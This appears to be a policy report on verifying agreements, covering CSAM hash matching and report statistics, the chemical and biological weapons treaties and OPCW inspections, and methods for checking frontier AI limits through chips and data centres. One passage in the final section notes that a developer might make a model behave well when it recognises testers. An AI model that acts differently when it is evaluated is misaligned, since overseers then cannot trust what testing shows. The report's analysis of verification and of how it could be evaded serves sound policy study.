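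Interpol's International Child Sexual Exploitation database helps police find children who appear in abuse images. Specialist officers in more than 60 countries can upload seized material, and software looks for the same child, room or object in other images. A school badge in a picture from one country and a hotel bedspread in a picture from another may lead to a child whom neither country's police could have found alone. Officers can also see whether someone has already identified the child. AI-made images make this work harder because investigators may spend days looking for a child who does not exist. The Council of Europe's committees suggested giving priority to material that shows real children, but officers first have to work out which images are real.

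### How software recognises a known image

A hash is a string of digits that software calculates from a file to identify it. An ordinary hash changes completely when a single pixel changes, so it can find only exact copies. Companies that look for CSAM therefore also use perceptual hashes, which stay almost the same when someone shrinks or compresses a picture. The best known is Microsoft's PhotoDNA.

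A very simple perceptual hash reduces a picture to a grid of 8 by 8 grey squares, then records 1 for each square brighter than average and 0 for each of the others, which gives 64 digits. A smaller copy of the same picture might differ in three digits, while an unrelated picture would typically differ in about 32. If the company counts anything up to eight differences as a match, the software finds the copy and ignores the unrelated picture. A higher limit would find copies that had been edited more heavily, but would also match more innocent pictures.

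Hash matching works well for CSAM because people share the same images for years. Fewer than half of the 29.4 million images that companies sent to NCMEC in 2025 were unique, and pictures of one child have appeared in its reports more than 1.4 million times over 20 years. NCMEC's analysts review an image at least three times before adding its hash to the list they share with companies. At the end of 2025, the list had more than 12.1 million hashes, and 78 companies had chosen to use it.

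Hash matching cannot detect a newly generated image because the image is not yet on the list of known material. Once analysts add it, software can recognise copies, but by then the person who made it may have produced hundreds of others. Hash matching can still detect a known image that someone has slightly altered with AI.

Companies look for new images with classifiers, AI models that estimate whether a picture shows abuse. Classifiers make more mistakes than matching against a carefully checked list, because they have to infer what the picture shows and how old the person in it is. A human reviewer often has to make the final decision.

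### What the yearly figures count

The CyberTipline received 21.3 million reports in 2025. The 2023 and 2024 figures below come from Fight the New Drug, a campaign group, and the generative AI figures come from NCMEC.

| Year | All reports | Reports involving generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 36.2 million | 4,700 |
| 2024 | 20.5 million | 67,000 |
| 2025 | 21.3 million | First 1.5 million, later revised to more than 400,000 |

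Amazon was responsible for most of the 2025 revision. It had scanned billions of files from the public web before training its AI models, and sent 1,098,047 reports of possible CSAM. Its staff later reviewed the files and found that only 4,376 were CSAM. Amazon withdrew the other 99.6% of the reports. Without them, the 2025 total would be about 20.3 million reports.

When CSAM is rare among the files scanned, even a very small error rate can make nearly all matches false. If Amazon scanned two billion files, its software wrongly flagged only about one in 1,800, but these errors still made up nearly all of its matches. Amazon had set a loose matching threshold so as not to miss any CSAM.

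None of Amazon's reports concerned AI-made images. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* explains that the reporting form had a single "Generative AI" box, which companies ticked for very different reasons. In July 2025 the New York Times had presented the 485,000 reports from the first half of the year as a flood of AI-made images, although 380,000 of them came from Amazon. The press release for a Senate bill then repeated the mistake. NCMEC could not easily have corrected it, because Amazon's reports contained "very little to almost no information", according to the CyberTipline's director, quoted in The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026).

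The revised total still covers several different things, according to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*:

| Type of report, 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| Users putting existing CSAM into an AI tool or altering it, without a text prompt | More than 145,000 |
| Users trying to generate CSAM from an uploaded file and a text prompt | More than 30,000 |
| CSAM in training data | More than 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-made CSAM | More than 7,000 |
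| Other uses, such as sexual chats | More than 3,000 |
| AI involved, but the report does not explain how | More than 200,000 |

These figures can also be too low. Between 2023 and 2025, NCMEC's staff identified more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-made, but the companies that sent them had marked only about 11,000. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and removes CSAM, identified more than 8,000 AI-made images and videos in 2025, 14% more than in 2024. Its analysts look for obvious mistakes, among other signs, according to Euronews' *‘Infinite violations’* (2026). As image generators improve, analysts will find fewer such mistakes and may take more AI images for photographs.

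Percentage increases can also mislead when the starting number is small. HEJNU reports that the IWF found 26,385% more AI-made videos in 2025 than in 2024. The increase was real, but the IWF had found only 13 such videos in 2024.

The number of reports depends on what people notice and report, so it can change even when the amount of abuse does not. The total fell sharply in 2024 partly because NCMEC let companies combine reports about the same viral image. Reports of child sex trafficking from online platforms rose from 8,480 in 2023 to 105,877 in 2025 after Congress required companies to report it, according to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026). A company that stops looking for abuse will also send fewer reports, however much abuse is on its service. The figures are more useful for planning how many analysts NCMEC needs than for judging whether a treaty has made children safer.

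### The dispute over private messages

A company can check only the files it can see. Apps such as WhatsApp and Signal use end-to-end encryption, so only the sender and the recipient can read a message. To detect CSAM there, the app would have to check pictures on the user's phone before encrypting them, which is called client-side scanning. Apple announced a version of this in 2021 for photos being uploaded to its cloud storage, but dropped the plan the following year after security researchers and privacy groups protested.

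The main political dispute has been in the European Union. In 2022 the European Commission proposed letting authorities order messaging services to scan for known CSAM, new CSAM and grooming. After three years of disagreement, member governments agreed in November 2025 on a negotiating position without compulsory scanning.

Opponents object that such software would search everyone's messages without suspicion of a crime. Once it was on every phone, a government could add political pictures to the list, and users could not tell. False matches would also do more damage than they did at Amazon, because the files would be private. If people sent 10 billion pictures a day and the software wrongly flagged one in a million, it would flag 10,000 innocent pictures a day, some of them family photographs.

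Supporters reply that matching hashes reveals nothing about pictures that do not match, and that a company could require several matches before anyone looked at an account. They also point out that the children in the images have a right to privacy, which each new copy violates. If companies cannot detect CSAM in encrypted messages, police lose leads that might help them find a child who is still being abused. Users can still report messages they receive, but offenders who exchange images have no reason to report each other.

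The reply is fairly convincing for known images on services that can already read their users' files. It is much weaker for new images in encrypted messages, where the software must rely on a classifier and ordinary users have the most to lose from its errors. AI makes this dispute harder to settle because it increases the share of CSAM that isn't on any hash list.

### Testing whether a model can make CSAM

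Stopping a model from producing CSAM would avoid some of these problems. But the most direct way to test the safeguards is to ask the model for CSAM, and if it complies, the tester may have committed a crime. American federal law prohibits knowingly producing or possessing CSAM and has no general exception for research. Developers therefore often test indirectly. For example, they might check whether a model will make sexual images of adults and, separately, whether it can make ordinary images of children. A model that can do both can probably combine them, but these tests do not show how well the safeguards work against someone determined to get round them.

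Amazon wrote that it knew of no case in which its models had generated CSAM. Outsiders would find that claim hard to check without taking the same legal risk.

In November 2025 the British government proposed an exception in an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill. Ministers could authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations such as the IWF to test whether models can produce CSAM, under rules on how to store and destroy the results. The testers could also check for extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. Testing could start only after the bill had passed and ministers had chosen the testers and set the rules. The law would permit testing but would not require developers to hand over their models, before or after release.

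The UN convention leaves room for laws of this kind. Its article on hacking tools explicitly exempts authorised testing of a computer system. The article on CSAM has no such clause, but it covers only conduct "without right". According to the chair's notes, most governments wanted these words so they could exempt police work and scientific or medical uses. Countries can therefore authorise testers, but a tester authorised in Britain could still be prosecuted for the same work in another country. An international agreement could solve this if each member recognised the others' authorised testers.

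#### Independent tests of chatbots

Charities don't need special permission to test how a chatbot responds to a child who is lonely or wants to lose weight, because this testing involves much less legal risk. Common Sense Media (2026) launched the Youth AI Safety Institute in May 2026. The institute, which compares its work to crash-testing cars, will test the products that children use most and publish the results. It will also write safety standards and release tests that developers can run on their own models.

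Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation and Pinterest help fund the institute, along with investors and charitable foundations. Common Sense Media's *We're crash-testing AI* acknowledges that some funders make products the institute tests. The institute decides for itself what to test and publish, and funders' current employees may not sit on its advisory board. Common Sense Media has published assessments that found risks to teenagers in ChatGPT and Claude, which is some evidence that it will criticise its funders' products.

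The comparison with crash tests is a little generous. Insurance companies pay for one of the main American car-testing organisations, and they save money when cars are safer. An AI developer that pays for tests of its own chatbot has more mixed interests. Government funding or a compulsory fee on all developers would reduce the conflict of interest, as with the research under the Paris charter. The institute also has no legal power to examine a model before release or to stop a company from selling it, though it goes further than the charter, which leaves testing to the companies.

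### Who checks the governments

This system can find illegal images, show that a company sends poor reports and lead police to an offender, but it depends on governments to act on what it finds. Foreign police cannot search a suspect's home in Spain, and NCMEC cannot make the Spanish police open an investigation. Police may tell NCMEC what became of a report, but NCMEC cannot penalize a government that ignores every report.

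NCMEC publishes the number of reports for each country, but these figures are weak evidence of whether a government keeps its promises. A low number might mean a country has few offenders, or that its people mostly use local services that do not report to NCMEC. The second explanation is likely for China, which blocks many American platforms.

The treaties provide for some supervision. The Lanzarote Committee compares its members' laws and practices and makes recommendations, as it did on online abuse in 2022. Like the committees for the UN treaties on children, it works mainly from what governments report, and it cannot send inspectors to check how police handled a case.

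Members of the UN convention will hold a conference to review how they apply it. In January 2026 governments failed to agree on how charities and other outside groups could take part. According to Anjum and Abdalla, one idea under discussion would restrict these groups from referring to the situation in particular countries. A charity with evidence that a government was ignoring reports of abuse might then be unable to name that government at the conference.

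## How the chemical weapons ban came to have inspectors

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention let international inspectors into their chemical plants, and no agreement on children gives anyone a similar power. Governments finished the convention in 1992, two decades after a much weaker treaty on biological weapons. They had deliberately separated the two subjects because biological weapons looked easier to agree on, so the history is a fairly direct test of how settling the easier part first affects agreement on the rest.

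### The Geneva Protocol of 1925

Poison gas killed about 90,000 soldiers in the First World War. In June 1925 governments signed the Geneva Protocol, which forbids the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but lets countries make and store them. The United States had first proposed a ban on poison gas exports, which were then unrestricted (Arms Control Law, *The Geneva Protocol at 90, Part 1*, 2015). Countries without a chemical industry objected that an export ban would leave them defenceless against countries that had one, so the delegates settled for a ban on use.

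Several states then reserved the right to reply in kind if an enemy used such weapons first. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, these reservations reduced the Protocol to a promise not to use the weapons first. The largest military powers kept building stocks, and the United States did not ratify the Protocol until 1975.

### Britain's proposal to split the subject

After the Second World War, diplomats discussed chemical and biological weapons together for years without result. In August 1968 Britain proposed dealing with biological weapons first. Armies had hardly used them and doubted their value, since a disease might spread back to the side that released it. But both superpowers had large stocks of chemical weapons, and neither would destroy its own without checking on the other. A March 1971 headline, listed in CBW Events' *UK and the Biological Weapons Convention negotiations*,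 summarised the British case as "Britain Favors Biological War Ban as Quicker".

The Soviet Union and many neutral and non-aligned countries objected, arguing that a new treaty should cover both kinds of weapon, as the Geneva Protocol had. The Soviet Union also warned that a ban on biological weapons alone might intensify the chemical arms race, according to NTI, an American nonprofit that works on weapons of mass destruction.

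The objectors had some reason to be suspicious, because the United States was using tear gas and defoliants in Vietnam. The historian Wright describes a 1969 UN resolution affirming that the Geneva Protocol covered such chemicals. Only the United States, Australia and Portugal voted against it. A treaty limited to biological weapons would let the United States disarm without discussing its use of chemicals in Vietnam.

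In November 1969 President Nixon unilaterally gave up biological weapons and ordered plans for disposing of the American stock. The Soviet Union did not agree to negotiate on the basis Britain had proposed until 30 March 1971. In an exchange recorded in UK Parliament's *Treaty on Chemical and Biological Warfare*, the British minister Joseph Godber called this "a welcome development" and agreed with another member that a deal on chemical weapons was now doubly urgent. That August the two superpowers submitted identical drafts, and negotiators finished the text in September.

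The easier part took about three years and produced the Biological Weapons Convention (1972). It bans a whole class of weapons but provides no inspectors. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the suspect may have a veto. In Article IX, members promised to negotiate on chemical weapons in good faith, "with a view to reaching early agreement", but set no deadline.

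The Soviet Union broke the treaty almost at once. The Arms Control Association's *The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) At A Glance* notes that the Soviet Union maintained an enormous biological weapons programme after ratifying, although it was one of the three governments that kept the treaty's documents. Iraq, which had signed but not ratified, also had a secret programme, and nobody had the right to look for either programme.

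### Did the split delay the chemical ban?

Agreement on chemical weapons took 21 years, a delay of the kind the objectors had feared. Governments had already banned the weapons that most frightened the public, so they were under less pressure to finish. The arms race also continued. In their account of the 1974 chemical talks, Goldblat and Perry Robinson described a fear that binary weapons would replace the old ones. These are shells that hold two less dangerous chemicals and mix them into nerve gas in flight. The United States began producing them in 1987, and the Soviet Union developed new nerve agents.

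Separating the biological and chemical weapons talks should be judged against what joint talks would have achieved, and joint talks had been getting nowhere. A chemical ban faced obstacles unrelated to the split. Both superpowers thought chemical weapons useful, and the Soviet Union resisted foreign inspectors on its territory, as it had in the talks on nuclear testing. Direct American–Soviet talks on chemical weapons lapsed in 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. In 1981 the United States accused the Soviet Union of supplying toxins for use in Southeast Asia. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat*, a booklet from later in the decade, presents this as fact, though many scientists came to doubt the evidence. Even without a separate biological treaty, these two governments were unlikely to let each other inspect their arsenals.

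The talks progressed when relations between the superpowers improved, with no change to the earlier split between biological and chemical weapons. In 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev's government accepted challenge inspections that the suspected state could not refuse. In 1990 the superpowers agreed to destroy most of their chemical stocks, and in 1991 the United States gave up its demand to keep some until other countries had joined.

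#### The war between Iran and Iraq

Iraq used mustard gas and nerve agents against Iranian troops from 1983, and in March 1988 its air force killed thousands of Kurdish civilians in the town of Halabja. Iraq belonged to the Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of chemical weapons, so the war showed that a ban on use could do little alone. It also showed that a medium-sized country could build a chemical arsenal with equipment and ingredients from Western companies, which gave the superpowers a reason to want a treaty that bound every country.

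Governments responded to Iraq's use of gas in stages. In 1988 the Security Council and the General Assembly endorsed a mechanism under which the UN Secretary-General can investigate alleged use of chemical or biological weapons (The Trench, *Meaning of Emergency Assistance*, 2018). In January 1989, 149 states met in Paris and called for a complete ban, but some Arab governments were reluctant to give up chemical weapons while Israel had nuclear ones, and Egypt still has not joined the treaty. The war probably sped up the treaty but would not have been enough by itself, since Iraq had been using gas for four years before the Soviet position changed.

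Cold War mistrust therefore explains most of the delay better than the split does. The split may have done more harm to efforts to control biological weapons. If governments had kept the two subjects together, a joint treaty in 1992 might have put both under the same inspectors, whereas the separate biological treaty kept the weak terms of 1971. But waiting for a joint treaty would have left the world without any ban on making biological weapons for two more decades, and disputes over how to inspect laboratories might have delayed the chemical ban too.

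### Practice inspections and the chemical industry

The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, so the chemical negotiators could not draw on it for inspection experience. Some of that experience came from the 1987 missile treaty. American and Soviet teams began inspecting each other's missile sites in 1988, and the agency that the United States had created for this work soon began preparing for chemical inspections too. Experience thus passed from one narrow treaty to another, though both covered weapons that inspectors could count.

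Chemical plants posed a new problem because most belonged to private companies making legal products. From the late 1980s, governments rehearsed inspections at plants in their own countries. A team received a mock declaration of what the plant made and tried to check it by touring the site, reading production records and taking samples. Negotiators learned from the trials which of their draft rules would work, and companies got an idea of what inspectors would need to see.

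Britain also held practice inspections at military bases that held secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. Officials covered equipment, switched off computers and let inspectors see only a few rooms, which the inspectors chose at random. They found that inspectors could still see enough to judge whether the base was hiding chemical weapons. The convention adopted this approach under the name managed access.

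Companies worried about their trade secrets, but they also had a reputation to repair. Western firms had supplied Iraq, and German firms had helped Libya build a weapons plant. Industry representatives advised the negotiators in Geneva and backed a ban at a conference in Canberra in 1989. In return they got confidentiality rules, short inspections at low-risk plants, and exemptions for small quantities.

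The treaty also restricts trade in some chemicals with countries that stay out. American chemical companies had much to lose from inspections, but they wanted to keep those sales, so they lobbied the Senate to approve the convention in 1997. Downs and colleagues' argument about starting with eager states requires this kind of penalty for outsiders.

### How the inspections work

The convention opened for signature in January 1993 and entered into force in April 1997. Its inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), is in The Hague and has about 500 staff. Its members approved a budget of €82.9 million for 2026, including €33.2 million for verification, according to OPCW (2025).

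#### Lists and declarations

Any toxic chemical, listed or not, counts as a chemical weapon if someone uses it, or means to use it, to kill or harm people through its toxic properties. In February 2026 five European governments concluded that someone had poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with epibatidine, a toxin first found in a South American frog. The OPCW's head replied that the convention covers such a use whether the poison comes from an animal or a laboratory (*Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026)).

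Inspectors use the lists, called schedules, to decide where to look. The schedules rank chemicals by how dangerous they are and how much peaceful industry needs them. Members can change the lists, and in 2019 they added the Novichok group of nerve agents, a year after attackers used one of them in the English city of Salisbury.

| Type of plant | Example | Inspectors may visit if it handles | Inspections in 2025 |
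|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin and ricin, which have almost no peaceful use | Any declared amount | 11 |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and to make mustard gas | More than 10 tonnes a year (for thiodiglycol) | 49 |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, a gas of the First World War now used to make plastics | More than 200 tonnes a year | 10 |
| Other chemical plants | Plants that make unlisted organic chemicals | More than 200 tonnes a year | 130 |

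Suppose a factory uses 50 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year to make ink. It reports this to a national authority. In Britain, that authority is part of the energy ministry, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*. The government passes the figures to the OPCW every year. The system therefore depends on domestic law, and by late 2025 only 131 of the 193 members had comprehensive legislation.

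#### Routine inspections

The OPCW chooses which plants to visit. It would give the ink factory's government 48 hours' notice, and the inspectors could stay for up to four days. Inspectors compare stocks and production records with the declaration, and look for signs that the plant makes something it has not declared, such as equipment an ink factory would not need. They seldom rely on chemical analysis. The OPCW planned only six sampling missions for 2025, according to its *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session* (2025).

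The 200 inspections in 2025 took place in 39 countries. Roughly 5,000 plants are subject to inspection, so the average plant would be inspected about once every 25 years, though inspectors visit plants with more dangerous chemicals more often. The OPCW plans 210 industry inspections for 2026 and 241 for 2027, but in March it warned that rising travel costs and poor security in several countries might prevent it from completing the 2026 programme. In late 2025, 32 members were behind on their contributions.

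#### Destruction under watch

A member with chemical weapons has to declare them and destroy them in front of inspectors, who count the munitions and monitor the process until nothing usable remains. Members declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents, and by July 2023 inspectors had verified the destruction of every declared stockpile. This took 2,053 inspections at 46 destruction sites, according to NACWC, India's national authority for the convention. Fourteen countries had also declared 97 production plants, of which they destroyed 74 and converted 23 to peaceful use.

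Destroying the weapons took far longer than planned. The final deadline for stockpiles was April 2012, and the United States finished 11 years late, mainly because burning or neutralising old munitions near towns was slow and expensive. Japan is still destroying weapons that its army abandoned in China during the Second World War. By January 2026 it had dealt with 149,378 of 174,417 declared items. Xinhua's *China urges Japan to accelerate destruction of abandoned chemical weapons* (2026) reports China's complaint that Japan has missed its deadlines four times and may miss the next, in 2027. The treaty survived both delays, perhaps because inspectors could show that the work was continuing.

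#### Challenge inspections

Routine inspections cover only places that a government has declared, but any member can demand a challenge inspection anywhere in another member's territory. The suspected state cannot refuse, and the OPCW's executive council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. The suspected state must bring the team to the edge of the site within 36 hours of its arrival in the country and let it inside within 108 hours, subject to managed access.

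The United States had proposed inspections "anywhere, anytime" in 1984, when the Soviet Union was sure to refuse. After the Soviet Union accepted them, American defence officials began to worry about foreigners entering their own secret facilities, and by 1991 the United States wanted weaker rules. As a result, a country can delay inspectors' access for up to 108 hours, which might be long enough to remove a small laboratory.

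No state has ever requested a challenge inspection. A government that did so might have to reveal its intelligence, and if the inspectors found nothing, the accused state could claim that they had cleared it. The accused state could also demand an inspection in return. After the Salisbury poisoning, Britain asked the OPCW to help identify the nerve agent but did not demand to inspect sites in Russia. The threat of an inspection may still deter some cheating, but probably less than it once did, because no state has requested one in nearly 30 years.

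### What Syria hid

Syria joined the convention in September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Despite the civil war, other countries helped to destroy nearly all of them by the end of 2014, which was a considerable success.

But Syria had not declared everything. From 2014 the OPCW's experts identified 26 gaps and contradictions in its declarations, some involving large quantities of chemical agents. Investigators also found that Syrian forces had kept using chemical weapons. In January 2026 they concluded that a government helicopter had dropped at least one cylinder of toxic gas on Kafr Zeita in October 2016, injuring 35 people. The team that names the perpetrators dates from 2018, but Syria did not let it in until February 2025, two months after Bashar al-Assad's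 government fell.

The new government has given inspectors far better access. They visited 20 sites in the first year, found traces of nerve agents and collected tens of thousands of documents, which confirmed that the old government had hidden parts of its programme. More than 100 places may have been involved. By March 2026 only seven of the 26 issues were closed. Even with the government's cooperation, inspectors can arrive too late. In January they went to a base near Aleppo to examine 75 suspicious cylinders and learned that someone had taken them to a scrapyard a month earlier.

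The inspectors were thus quite good at noticing inconsistencies in Syria's account but much worse at finding what it had left out. They could not force their way into a site, and Russia's veto in the Security Council protected Syria from punishment. OPCW members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, after the attacks had mostly stopped.

The inspectorate also cannot open an inquiry unless a government asks it to, so it has only monitored reports of chemical weapons in Sudan's civil war. At Ukraine's request, it has confirmed that samples from the front line there contained tear gas. The convention forbids tear gas as a method of warfare but lets police have it, and members do not have to allow regular inspections of their tear gas stocks.

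### Did biological weapons get inspectors too?

The chemical treaty gave new hope to people who wanted to repair the biological one. In September 1994 a special conference agreed on a mandate to negotiate stronger measures (Dando and Whitby, 2025, *The Chemical Weapons Convention as a Model for WMD Elimination*). The resulting draft protocol borrowed much of the chemical treaty's design, including declarations, visits to declared sites, investigations of suspected violations and a new international organisation. During the last four years of the negotiation, its members could observe a working chemical inspectorate.

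Even so, the United States rejected the draft protocol to the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention (BTWC) in July 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose military and commercial secrets. *Efforts to Strengthen the BTWC with a Legally Binding Protocol* (Mathews, 2022) reports that the talks stopped in August and that attempts to restart them, including one in 2011, also failed. American drug companies had opposed routine visits, whereas chemical companies had helped to design the visits for the chemical weapons ban.

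Biological weapons were also harder to inspect for than chemical ones. A nerve gas programme needs tonnes of particular ingredients, which inspectors can compare with records. That method is of little use for biological weapons, because a laboratory can grow a large amount of a dangerous microbe from a tiny sample. AI models pose a similar difficulty because they can be copied. The fermenters that grow the microbe may be the same ones that make vaccines, and NTI points out that any country with a developed pharmaceutical industry could make biological weapons.

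Some of the OPCW's expertise does carry over where the two treaties overlap. Toxins such as ricin come from living things but act as poisons, so both treaties cover them. In the OPCW's first trial test of how well laboratories identify toxins, which ended in March 2025, 23 of 28 laboratories achieved the top score. OPCW inspectors have also worked for the UN Secretary-General's mechanism, which could investigate a biological attack. These skills help after an attack but would be much less useful for finding a secret programme.

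#### The talks in 2026

In 2022 members of the Biological Weapons Convention created a working group to strengthen it, which put verification back on the agenda after 21 years. The group is again borrowing from the chemical treaty. A proposed body to advise on new science is modelled on the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board, according to CBW Events' *The closure of the Sixth Session and some reflections* (2025). Members have also agreed in principle to enlarge the convention's small support unit, but CBW Events (2026) reported in February that the text left the number of new staff blank.

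By late August delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5% of the draft report of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) working group. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) describes what remained unsettled, including trade sanctions and whether the new bodies must decide by consensus. Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions, and the United States questioned whether verification measures should be legally binding. Inspections are further off than the 93.5% figure suggests, because the agreed passages on verification mostly list what a further working group might discuss.

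When the group's final session opened on 7 December 2026, Guterres told delegates that the treaty still has no way to verify compliance (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026). Any member can block the group's report, which is due to go to a review conference in 2027. In August the Italian ambassador, Leonardo Bencini, warned that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". A few individual delegates have begun to wonder whether a different forum would work better. Richard Guthrie, who writes the CBW Events reports, thinks the Geneva Protocol would be an obvious choice.

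## Whether child-safety checks would help verify frontier AI rules

Governments prepared for the chemical weapons ban by practising inspections at real chemical plants. A child-safety agreement could prepare for limits on frontier AI in the same way only if its testers practised skills that later inspectors would need.

### Products and data centres

A rule that chatbots must not harm children covers products that anyone can use. Testers can pose as children and record the answers, as one charity did with ChatGPT. Company records show which complaints came in and what staff did about them. Incident reports from parents, schools and doctors can reveal problems that the tests missed. Although a company can conceal some of this evidence, its customers can still see the product.

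A limit on training may apply to a model that has no customers yet, so the evidence has to come from where chips are located and from data centres' records, electricity use and staff. Checking a limit on deployment requires much of the same evidence, because tests of public products would miss a model that a state used secretly. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* adds that a dishonest developer might recognise the testers and make the model behave well for them, and that a model's answers do not show how the developer trained it.

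The paper divides verification of a frontier agreement into four tasks:

- confirm that developers have described their work accurately
- confirm that this work follows the rules
- make sure that known data centres are not doing other work in secret
- make sure that there are no hidden data centres

Child-safety testing is practice for the second task, testing models, but a government that wants to cheat will exploit whichever task inspectors do worst. Suppose inspectors would catch 80% of violations in known data centres but only 20% in hidden ones. Better model tests might raise detection in known data centres to 95%, but a cheating government would still build a hidden one, where the chance of discovery would remain 20%. The earlier worked example, in which about 56% of the child-safety capacity had to transfer, is too generous if none of that capacity helps to find hidden chips.

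### Methods for checking chips

The simplest method is to count chips. Owners register them, inspectors check a random sample of serial numbers, and cameras show whether anyone moves them. New chips are easier to register than old ones because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced kinds. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that this kind of inspection could be ready in less than a year.

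Counting chips does not show what they are doing. To find out, inspectors could require a developer to save copies of a model at intervals during training. They would rerun one randomly chosen interval on computers both sides trust and check whether the result matched the next saved copy. They would then add up all the declared work and compare it with what the chips could have done in that time. Power meters would provide a separate estimate of how much work the chips did.

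Small errors in accounting for chip use matter when verifying limits on AI training. An Nvidia H100 chip performs very roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training. A data centre with 10,000 of them has 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If inspectors cannot account for a tenth of those, the missing 720,000 chip-hours are enough for about 10²⁴ operations, the upper limit on training in MIRI's draft treaty.

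Another method is to limit how fast groups of chips can exchange data. Chips that train a large model together have to exchange huge amounts of data, while a chatbot's written answers contain very little. Inspectors could let groups of, say, 128 chips communicate freely among themselves but only slowly with the outside, so that the groups could answer users' questions but not train a large model together.

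The table combines the main proposals from the two 2025 papers with the limits that the papers themselves describe.

| Method | What it can show | Readiness | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry and physical inspection | Whether declared chips are where they should be | Under a year | Governments must admit inspectors, who may still miss undeclared chips |
| Location signals from chips | Roughly where a chip is | Two to four years | Anyone who extracts a chip's secret key can fake its location |
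| Records that the chips themselves sign | Which code, data and model a chip ran | At least two years for secure new chips, and longer to replace old ones | Current chips are probably not secure enough |
| Devices that record data passing between chips | Whether the traffic fits the declared work | Needs more research | The strongest versions require redesigned hardware |
| Repeating samples of work and measuring power | Whether declared work explains the chips' use | Needs more research and trusted computers | Small violations can hide in the margin of error |
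| Slow links between groups of chips | Whether the groups could train a model together | Possible with minor changes to existing technology | May obstruct permitted image and video services, and new training methods may get round it |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Any kind of violation | Ready soonest | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| National intelligence | Any kind of violation | In use for other treaties | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

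Neither paper presents a complete system that governments could install now. Most of the methods need years of research, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* expects that states could get round the methods based on chips and attached devices until research makes substantial progress. The record of secure hardware supports this caution. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security chip that had a high security certification. Replacing insecure AI chips would also be expensive, since four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

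Insiders are a more immediate source of evidence. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors and Google's on Gemini lists 1,254, so a secret project of that size would require many people to keep quiet. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) also notes that few people can currently advance frontier AI, which makes it easier for inspectors to know whom to interview. But AI is taking over more of the research, so a future project might need far fewer people.

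### Progress in 2026

Researchers have since designed some of the missing equipment. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a device that sits between a data centre and the outside world and calculates a hash of everything that passes through. The inspectors receive only the hashes, so they learn nothing about the developer's model. Later they pick some hashes at random, and the developer has to send the matching data to a secure facility for checking. If one record in a thousand is false, checking 3,200 records gives a 96% chance of finding at least one false one.

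The design also protects the developer. A splitter in the optical cable lets the developer see everything sent to the inspectors, so neither side has to trust the other's processors. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. But the device works only if guards or cameras make sure that no other cable leaves the building, and it cannot detect an undeclared data centre.

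#### Locating chips

American export controls have prompted work on tracking chips. One method measures how quickly a chip replies to a signal from a server in a known place. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes five milliseconds, the chip can be at most about 500 kilometres away. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) includes this among the methods the United States could introduce in about a year. The 2025 paper's estimate of two to four years assumes that a powerful state is trying to defeat the system, which is harder to prevent than smuggling.

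*Tracking AI Chips*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, also recommends such signals, with physical inspections to follow up leads. It says the signals are likely to help enforcement at a feasible cost, but that their shortcomings have received too little attention.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking rules in the proposed Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told Representative Bill Foster that it could carry them out, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster is a cosponsor of the bill, and Nvidia put nothing in writing.

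The bill lets the government choose among methods, including "periodic" inspections. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that this wording does not require surprise visits, so a company might have time to move its chips. Rehman has no legal training, but a 2026 prosecution supports the concern. American prosecutors alleged that three men linked to the server maker Super Micro had conspired to smuggle chips to China. The men allegedly showed inspectors dummy servers with copied serial-number stickers, and one posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Inspectors need to be able to tell a working server from a dummy, a skill they would not learn by testing chatbots.

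#### Finding hidden data centres

The hardest task remains finding chips that a state has not declared. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates how the signs of a data centre become weaker as it gets smaller.

| Size, in H100 chips or their equivalent | Power | What is visible from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10 megawatts | Large cooling plant, unusual for a building of this size |
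| 1,000 | About 1 megawatt | Cooling equipment like that of a hospital or supermarket |
| 100 | About 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

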